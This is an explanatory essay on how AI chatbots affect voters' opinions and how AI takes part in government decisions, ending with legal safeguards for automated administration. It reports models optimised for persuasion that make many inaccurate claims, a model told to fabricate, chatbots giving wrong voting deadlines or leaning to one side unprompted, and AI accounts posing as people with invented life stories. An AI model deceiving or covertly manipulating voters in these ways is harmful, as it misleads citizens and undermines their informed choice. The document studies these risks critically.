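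## How AI changes voters' opinions

Suppose the city elects a mayor while residents are still arguing about the buses. The candidates are Adams, who would keep Route 4, and Baker, who would keep Route 9. AI could affect the vote in three ways. Baker's campaign could use a chatbot to try to persuade residents. Residents could ask an ordinary chatbot about the candidates and get answers that favour Baker, although nobody at the company that made it intended this. Or most residents could rely on the same two or three chatbots and come to think alike, even if the chatbots favoured neither candidate.

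American campaigns experimented with AI text messages before the November 2026 midterm elections, to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, found that 21 per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, but only 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for.

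### Measuring a persuasion effect

A persuasion effect is the average change in opinion or voting intention that a message or conversation causes. To measure one, researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, such as "The city should keep Route 9", on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign each person to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, which might chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and then ask everyone again. If the average afterwards is 58 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the persuasion effect is 8 points. Without a control group, researchers could mistake changes that would have happened anyway for persuasion.

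An average effect of 8 points on a 100-point scale does not show how many people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 8 points, leaving most people on the side they started on, or 8 people in 100 might have gone from total opposition to total support while the other 92 did not move. These two outcomes would have very different consequences in an election.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

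*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. Each of 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular view on one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

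Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions 41 per cent further than reading 200 words by the same model. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its sample was far smaller.

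Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Developers' work after that initial training mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably about the same size.

The researchers also trained models to be persuasive. Their most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's permission or safeguards.

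In the British experiments, using voters' personal information added only about 0.4 points to AI's persuasive effect on average, and no method of using it added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from customised messages. Many people fear, however, that AI will persuade by exploiting personal information. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes most scholars as convinced that this "microtargeting" works, although it depends on different groups responding differently to the same message.

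Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, were much more persuasive. Each model received one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or simply be as persuasive as possible. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told simply to be persuasive. Models told to make moral appeals moved opinions by less than 8.3 points. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

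The claims became less accurate as their number grew. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of claims across all the experiments as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share was 62 per cent when it was instructed to use facts and 78 per cent under other instructions. David Rand, a senior author of the work, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The likelier explanation is that a model instructed to produce as many facts as possible runs out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence that falsehoods are no more persuasive than truth, because the instruction raised the proportion of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

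Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a developer who combined the most effective methods could build a chatbot that shifts opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed with it at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of the chatbot's claims would be inaccurate.

### Champion debaters and real candidates

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The AI beat them by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Among people who had opposed the view in question, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the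 group of persuaders.

Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The experiments used only text between strangers, so they don't show how AI would compare with a neighbour talking face to face.

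Other researchers have studied persuasion in actual elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger when the model discussed policy instead of personality, and among people who had opposed the candidate. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. For a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double figures, perhaps because voters had weaker opinions about it than about Trump.

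For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, although a point on a scale of support is not the same as a point of the vote. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) made a more direct comparison and found that seven leading models changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive, and xAI's Grok was the least. The models also moved people further towards Democratic positions than Republican ones. But on both issues tested, the Democratic position was to support a policy and the Republican position was to oppose it, so the models may have been better at arguing for policies than against them.

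Lin and colleagues instructed their models to stick to the facts, and most of the models' claims were accurate, but the models supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in every country. The reason is unclear. The models may have had less information about good arguments for the right, or may have repeated errors that were common in their training data.

### From a survey to an election

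Suppose that 100,000 people vote in the mayoral election and 20 per cent of them consult a chatbot that moves 3 in every 100 of its users from Adams to Baker. Then 600 people, or 0.6 per cent of voters, switch. Adams loses 600 votes and Baker gains 600, so the margin changes by 1,200 votes, or 1.2 percentage points. If half the effect fades before polling day, the margin changes by 0.6 points. Either change would decide a very close race, but not most others.

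The effect fades with time. About a third of it remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after the same period. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the contest with human persuaders five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the city's chatbot lost its influence at the same rate, a conversation five to ten months before the election would change the margin by only about 0.2 points.

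The assumption that 3 in 100 would switch is also uncertain. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments had agreed to talk to the AI and, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, knew it would try to persuade them, but residents can close the chat window. A typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give a campaign that much time without pay. This matters because the number of people a campaign can reach is often more important for mass persuasion than how persuasive it is. Those who did talk for that long might already support Baker, so they would have no vote to switch. Adams could also use a chatbot, and the two effects might cancel out.

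Some differences between the laboratory and ordinary life could make the effect larger. People in the experiments usually had one short conversation, but a resident might consult the same assistant every day for years. Repeated conversations could renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or they could make the resident better at noticing a slant. No experiment has yet followed voters long enough to show which happens.

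### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can affect an election without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates, for example by giving a voter the wrong deadline. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products in 63 close midterm races. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have made somebody miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. About one in three of Claude's answers to these questions was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

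The products failed to answer 32 per cent of the voting questions asked in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions asked in English.

Other tests found similar problems. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, judged 29 per cent of chatbots' answers to general questions in English to be incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of election day as 4 November, a day late. For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for an address in every American county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that also appeared to be AI-generated. A campaign might therefore be able to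 mislead voters without its own chatbot, by publishing pages that popular chatbots would cite.

Chatbots dealt better with foreign propaganda, correctly debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, says in the article that search engines were never neutral either. Comparing chatbots with search engines seems fairer than expecting no errors, but voters have less reason to check a second source when they get an answer in confident prose than when they get a page of links.

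### Leaning without trying

A model can favour one side without anyone intending it, because of the text it learned from, the preferences of the people who rated its answers during training, or its developer's attempts to make it safe and polite. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with ordinary models over five exchanges. Nobody had asked the models to persuade anyone, but the Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) notes that models tend to take progressive positions when nobody has given them a persona.

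AI writing tools can also influence people's opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set to suggest phrases favouring one side. Those people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did their own answers in a survey afterwards, even though the assistant never argued with them. A resident of the city who used AI to finish a letter to the council might similarly come to agree with the views it suggested.

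Political bias in a chatbot may do less harm when it is open. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that a model persuades people less when they think it is biased. A chatbot with a reputation for fairness may therefore have more influence than an openly partisan one, even if both are equally biased.

Political bias in chatbots is hard to detect. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models with the help of experts, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". That figure combines three tests, so an accurate and balanced answer with a poor source would fail. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers contained a factual error, which is easier to interpret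 and still worrying because many voters use AI to check facts. In a poll described by Anchor Change, 43 per cent of voters who used or might use AI for political information gave fact-checking as a purpose. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts with a leftward slant, and Grok with a rightward one.

The same chatbot can also give different people different answers. Before the 2024 election, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected over 16 million responses. Fortune (2025) reports that the responses were sensitive to steering. Adam Berinsky, who studies how chatbots answer voters, warned against treating AI as a neutral source (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*), although his team thought it was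 too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

### Thinking alike

If many people relied on the same models, their opinions could become more alike without the average opinion changing. Suppose four residents rate their support for Route 9 at 10, 40, 60 and 90. They all ask the same chatbot about it, and afterwards their ratings are 40, 48, 52 and 60. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings has shrunk from 80 points to 20, but the average is still 50, so an ordinary persuasion experiment would show no effect.

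This could make a compromise easier, but it could also remove arguments that the city needs. The resident at 90 may have known something about hospital appointments that the chatbot left out. Convergence may also affect which options people think of more than which one they prefer, which would resemble unplanned agenda control. If no popular chatbot mentions a hospital shuttle, both sides may keep arguing about the two routes without considering it.

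There is little direct evidence that AI is making voters' opinions more alike. Low and colleagues found that AI delegates wrote fairly similar opinions, but those were the delegates' words, not their users' beliefs. *DeliberationBench* found no evidence that conversations with AI narrowed the gap between supporters of different parties, which counts against rapid convergence. Chatbots that adapt to their users might even push people's opinions apart. To find out, researchers would have to measure the spread of opinions as well as the average, over years rather than minutes.

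### When influence is illegitimate

Democracies depend on persuasion to gain and maintain authority, as Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, but this ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. An AI that told residents something true and relevant about Route 9 would help them authorise a decision with some understanding of it, which is what Slater asks for. So counting the opinions an AI changes is not enough to judge whether its influence is legitimate.

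Deception is the clearest wrong, because voters who believe a false promise have not really authorised what follows. With AI, voters may be misled without anyone intending to lie. Baker's campaign could tell its chatbot to use only facts, and a fifth of its claims might still be wrong. A campaign that knows this and uses the chatbot anyway is responsible for the falsehoods, much as a newspaper is responsible for printing a story it hasn't checked. Voters cannot be expected to catch the errors themselves. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied. When one conversation contains 37 claims, even a sceptical voter could check very few of them.

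A campaign can conceal that its messages come from a machine, who is paying for them or how many people are behind them. Labelling messages as AI-generated discloses only the first of these. Research so far has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive, so they are a poor defence against influence. People still have a good claim to know whom or what they are talking to. In 2025 it emerged that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had run AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum, some with invented life stories, without telling the members. The forum's moderators objected that members had not consented to an experiment.

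Coordinated AI accounts can hide how many people are behind them as well as who those people are. One operator could run 500 accounts that pose as bus passengers, disagree about details and all end up supporting Baker. Even residents who found no single post convincing might conclude that most of the city already supported Baker. The council can recognise 300 copies of a form letter sent to its consultation, but an AI could write 300 letters with different grievances, and the council might count them as 300 opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to converse with members of the public.

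Reaching many people is harder to condemn, because a popular newspaper does that too. However, a campaign that depends on human canvassers needs their cooperation. If Baker asked volunteers to tell residents something shameful, some would refuse or tell a reporter, and using a chatbot instead would remove that check. On the other hand, cheap persuasion could help a small patients' group compete with a well-funded campaign, and a rule against large-scale use of AI might mostly protect those who can already afford advertising.

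Whether the other side can reply matters more. Adams can answer a billboard because everyone can read it. If Baker's chatbot has 20,000 private conversations, Adams may never learn what it said, and a false claim could decide votes without anyone contradicting it. Campaigns could reduce this problem by publishing their chatbots' instructions and a sample of conversations with personal details removed. Even then, a developer could give one side a more effective chatbot than the other by deciding which positions its model will argue for. That would concern voters even if every claim were true and every message were labeled.

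### Who decides what is neutral

Neutrality can mean several things, though it seems the obvious standard for a chatbot that everyone uses. A neutral answer about the mayoral election might give Adams and Baker equal space, refuse to take sides, reflect the evidence or match the balance of public opinion. If Baker's plan would clearly cost more than Baker admits, an accurate answer would treat the two campaigns differently, and an answer that left out the extra cost would favour Baker.

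Companies mostly test whether a model treats both sides the same way. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, gives a model pairs of requests with opposing politics, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. A second model then grades whether the answers are equally helpful. A month earlier, OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. It looks for signs of bias, such as the model presenting political opinions as its own or covering only one side. These tests can detect a chatbot that writes a good speech for Baker and a feeble one for Adams, but they are less likely to detect one that treats both fairly but never mentions the shuttle. The companies also choose the questions and decide what counts as a fair answer.

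The United States government defines neutrality in an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models not to distort their answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of one. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

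A government can reasonably set standards for the tools its own officials use, and few people would want a tax office's chatbot to campaign for a party. The order's exception for visible judgements is also sensible, since concealed bias is more dangerous. But its example of bias is a set of ideas associated with its author's opponents, so a developer can't easily tell whether the government would be as pleased to see a lean to the right removed as a lean to the left. The ban on partisan judgements also concerns what developers do on purpose, while much of the evidence concerns leans that nobody intended. Although the order covers only federal purchases, a company that sells the same underlying model to everybody may find it simplest to change the model for everybody.

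An elected government has a mandate that a software company lacks, but it also has an interest in the next election, so it is a poor judge of what chatbots should tell voters about its record. Letting users choose their own chatbot's politics would avoid a single official standard, but many people would then hear only their own side. British broadcasting offers a possible model. Parliament requires broadcast news to show "due impartiality", and a regulator, Ofcom, applies the rule to particular programmes without ministers deciding each case. "Due" means that broadcasters need not give every view equal time.

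Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, can watch the same programme as everyone else, but a chatbot regulator would face millions of private answers that vary with the user and the wording of the question. It could ask test questions, as researchers do, but a company might learn to recognise them. It would also need a sample of real conversations, collected with users' consent, and would have to let people from different political parties challenge its judgements of those conversations.

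## How AI takes part in government decisions

A benefits claimant can't take an application to a rival office, the way a voter who distrusts one chatbot's account of an election can ask another. Suppose the city closes Route 9, and the national parliament creates a travel allowance for patients who struggle to reach a hospital. The agency that pays it uses AI to assess the 12,000 claims it receives each month. Patients might get an answer in an hour instead of six weeks, but if the answer is wrong, somebody has to be able to find out why and correct it.

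### Who answers for a refusal

An act of Parliament gives an allowance to anyone with "no reasonable means of transport". The minister issues guidance that a bus stop within 800 metres counts as reasonable means. The agency turns the guidance into a specification and buys software from a supplier. The supplier builds the software on another company's language model and writes the instructions that tell the model how to treat a doctor's letter. The model reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it.

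The political scientist Kaare Strøm described parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation like this, with a matching chain of accountability that runs back to the voters. Software adds links that were not designed with voters in mind. In a hypothetical case, a patient who can't walk the 500 metres to a bus stop is refused an allowance. The official who signed the refusal followed the software's recommendation. The agency's manager thought the supplier had dealt with doctors' letters. The supplier's system passed the agency's tests, but began to misread some letters after the model company released a new version of its model. The model company has never heard of the allowance. The minister can truthfully tell parliament that an official approved every decision.

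The minister must answer to parliament but doesn't know what went wrong, while the supplier's engineers could fix the fault but have no duty to the patient. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Most of the responsibility is lost where a contract replaces public law. An agency can recover some of it if the contract gives it the right to read the supplier's instructions, advance notice of any change to the model, and records detailed enough to reconstruct an old decision.

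Institutions matter more to accountability than the complexity of the technology does. Rost compares COMPAS, which scores people's risk of reoffending, with the AI medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that does only slightly better than untrained volunteers. Yet nobody systematically collects or investigates its errors, and Rost rates its accountability as "strained". The FDA reviews devices before companies can sell them, keeps a database of harmful incidents and can order recalls, and Rost rates accountability for these devices as "strong". The ratings are one person's judgement, but complexity doesn't easily explain the difference, since many of the devices are at least as complicated as COMPAS.

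### When human review becomes a formality

Governments usually answer worries about automated decisions by promising that a person will check them. One problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Those without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events that the aid would have missed, compared with 59 per cent for those who had the aid.

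Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over automated fraud checks. This may have made them wary, though even wary officials need time to review advice before they can disagree with it.

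Suppose three officials review the month's 12,000 travel claims, and each has 150 hours to do it. That gives them 2.25 minutes a claim, which is enough to read the AI's summary and check a fact or two, but not to telephone a doctor. If 2 per cent of the AI's decisions are wrong, there are 240 errors a month. If the officials catch a quarter of them, they sign the other 180 wrong decisions.

The agency could hire more officials or have its current ones focus on doubtful claims. The table assumes that an official who has about 20 minutes for a claim catches four out of five errors, and that the AI can pick out 1,500 doubtful claims containing half of all errors.

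| Arrangement | Claims reviewed | Minutes per claim | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 officials review everything | 12,000 | 2.25 | 60 | 180 |
| 3 officials review doubtful claims | 1,500 | 18 | 96 | 144 |
| 27 officials review everything | 12,000 | 20.25 | 192 | 48 |

Reviewing fewer claims catches more errors with the same staff, but no official looks at 10,500 of the claims. The AI decides those claims subject to appeal, and the agency should tell the claimants so. Hiring 24 more officials works best, but it might cancel most of the savings that led the agency to buy the software.

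In the first arrangement, the officials overrule the AI in only 0.5 per cent of cases. A manager can't tell from that figure whether the AI is excellent or the officials have stopped checking its recommendations. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, so they occasionally insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. A benefits agency could similarly include claims with recommendations it knows to be wrong, and count how many the officials catch.

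The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. Before an agency could rely on human reviewers, Green would require evidence that they can catch errors. That seems reasonable, since an agency could test its reviewers with planted errors in a few weeks.

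### Two benefits scandals

The worst failures of automated administration so far, including Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, happened without advanced AI such as language models.

From 2016 the Australian government used software to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, the software assumed they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported earning nothing. It then calculated a debt, and recipients who disagreed had to prove they did not owe it, often with payslips from years earlier.

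Some people appealed their debts and won. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government accepted their rulings in individual cases but kept using the method. It conceded that the method was unlawful only in late 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that a government department's lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method didn't fit the law.

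The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often made them repay a whole year's childcare benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many families fell deep into debt. From 2013 it chose which applications to check using a risk model that counted the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score, so they could not tell whether it was justified. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

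Software was only partly to blame for the two scandals. Dutch officials chose the all-or-nothing rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. The main problems with Robodebt were that people needed evidence they no longer had, and that a successful appeal did nothing for others in the same position. The opacity that worries philosophers was not the main problem there, because anyone could have understood the formula. Automation made both policies cheap to apply to very large numbers of people, so a bad rule did far more damage before anybody stopped it.

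### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone further than any other government in giving an AI an official title, though the AI's work has so far been much more modest than its title suggests. Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft by adapting one of OpenAI's models. According to DESIblitz, it has produced more than 36,000 official documents across nearly a million interactions.

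Albania's Prime Minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister on 11 September 2025. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reports that Diella would award all government contracts with private companies. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption", which had obvious appeal because Albania has struggled with corruption for decades and hopes to join the European Union by 2030.

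The legal basis was much more modest. The presidential decree issued the next day appointed only Rama. Its Article 2 gave him "a specific function", according to the presidency's statement in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, and Manila Bulletin (2025) reports that this was responsibility for the virtual minister's "creation and functioning". Three days later the president approved 16 human ministers, but not Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. Legally, then, Diella was software for which the prime minister was responsible. This was better for accountability than the announcement suggested, because the decree named someone whom parliament could question and dismiss.

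Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that opposition politicians still considered the decree unconstitutional and that the Democratic Party planned to take it to the Constitutional Court. On 18 September the government showed parliament a video in which an avatar in traditional dress gave a speech defending its own appointment. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, Fortune (2025) reports. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, complained to DW that the opposition had ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's record. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital children, which McCarthy Tétrault (2025) explains were AI assistants for the Socialist members of parliament.

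Diella was still answering questions on e-Albania. DW found no evidence in October 2025 that it had a real decision-making role, and the government had published no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. The government had announced an AI that would make decisions, but it planned for Diella to help officials draft the terms of a tender, set the conditions for bidders, fix the maximum price and check documents. A human expert would approve each recommendation.

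In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors acted against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). The prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By August 2026, courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash, but none of the accused had been indicted (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). The tender for Diella was not among the suspect ones. The headline of *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) therefore goes too far in describing the virtual minister as "wrapped up" in the scheme.

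Prosecutors suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Software that scores bids fairly would not protect a losing bidder from such violence, and it could even make corruption harder to detect. Soon after the announcement, Kayser-Bril warned in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that insiders could change a system's code or training data to favour a company without leaving a trace. AKSHI's director of AI told DESIblitz that "Everything is technically logged and monitored." But a log is a weak safeguard if the agency under suspicion keeps it, so an independent body would need its own copy.

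In early 2026, Diella still only helped people apply for services, according to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times report. Koha also mentions a German Council on Foreign Relations analysis that credited the AI ministry with making decisions on tenders more efficient and impartial. That seems doubtful, since Diella had not yet started to assess bids.

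On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new system in which a central purchasing body will buy on behalf of ministries. Technology will support every step while decisions "remain human", according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella will assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so companies will no longer have to collect certificates from various offices. That could be an improvement, especially for small firms. But Rama also said that the specifications, maximum prices and evaluation of bids would be "under Diella's supervision", and the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026) quotes him as saying that everything goes through Diella.

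Whether humans still make the decisions depends on what supervision means. An official who can choose a bid that Diella ranks third, and only has to record a reason, still makes the decision. But Diella largely decides if the software blocks that choice or if the official risks an investigation by making it. The government has not publicly settled this question, and it has not built the system. Rama said that it was ready to start work. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year, apparently 2027.

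Rama's own figures suggest that ordinary reforms can achieve a lot. Tenders without open competition fell from 31 per cent of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, before Diella had evaluated any bids, as far as anyone has reported. Romania's experience is also a reason to check what a government's AI does before debating its powers. In 2023 the country's prime minister held a live conversation with Ion, an AI "councillor" that was supposed to summarise citizens' wishes, but Kayser-Bril notes that the conversation was staged.

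### AI that drafts laws and rules

Less showy uses of AI may matter more. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and only afterwards did the councillor reveal that ChatGPT had written it. The law had the same authority as any other because elected members had voted for it, though they might have read it more carefully if they had known.

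American federal agencies have used AI both to remove rules and to write them. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to help abolish half of about 200,000 federal regulations by January 2026. The housing department had used it to review more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had misread the law in several places. By November 2025, the head of the federal personnel office had said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. Most of the regulations were still in force when the deadline passed.

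ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's chief lawyer told staff that rules needed to be good enough, not perfect. That standard would be sensible for a first draft, but it is alarming for the final text of a rule about aircraft.

Before an American agency can put such a draft into force, it must normally publish the proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. A court can also strike down a rule that lacks a reasoned basis. These steps make AI drafting fairly safe as long as people carry them out. But if drafting takes minutes instead of months, the same lawyers may have ten times as many drafts to check, and they will soon have too little time for each, like the three officials with the travel claims. An agency might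 then use AI to answer the comments too, so citizens who commented on an AI-drafted proposal would get their replies from AI.

The United Arab Emirates has the more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services, so that AI can track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. It also announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. An advisory member has no vote, so the system's formal role is also to recommend.

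The Emirati plan has a technical advantage, because a system that tracks a law's effects might spot harm years before a committee would. But the country's parliament, the Federal National Council, is mainly advisory, and citizens can't vote the government out, so a bad suggestion from the system meets fewer obstacles than it would in Washington. Whether such software is harmless or seriously concentrates power can therefore depend on a country's constitution.

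### What the law requires

Legal systems mostly protect people from bad administrative decisions by giving them reasons, an appeal and, more recently, a human decision-maker. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that constitutional due process requires officials to give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. This applies whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

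The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation keeps the 1995 directive's limits on fully automated decisions. An agency might try to avoid them by having an official sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough.

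The EU's AI Act is more specific about human oversight. For high-risk systems, including those that assess claims for public benefits, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too heavily and override its output. The agency using the system must give them the necessary training and authority. Anyone harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of AI's role in it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Public procurement isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so even if Albania joined the EU, the duties might not cover most of what Diella is supposed to do.

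American rules on oversight are easier to change. Abiri points to a 2024 memo from the White House budget office that required federal agencies to provide notice, human consideration and remedies when AI affected people's rights. The office replaced it in April 2025 with a memo that speeds up adoption but still provides for human oversight and appeals in "high-impact" uses. A future administration could drop those protections without a vote in Congress.

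None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. An agency could train its three officials thoroughly, give them full authority to overrule the AI, and still leave them only 2.25 minutes to review each claim.

### Proposals for rightful automation

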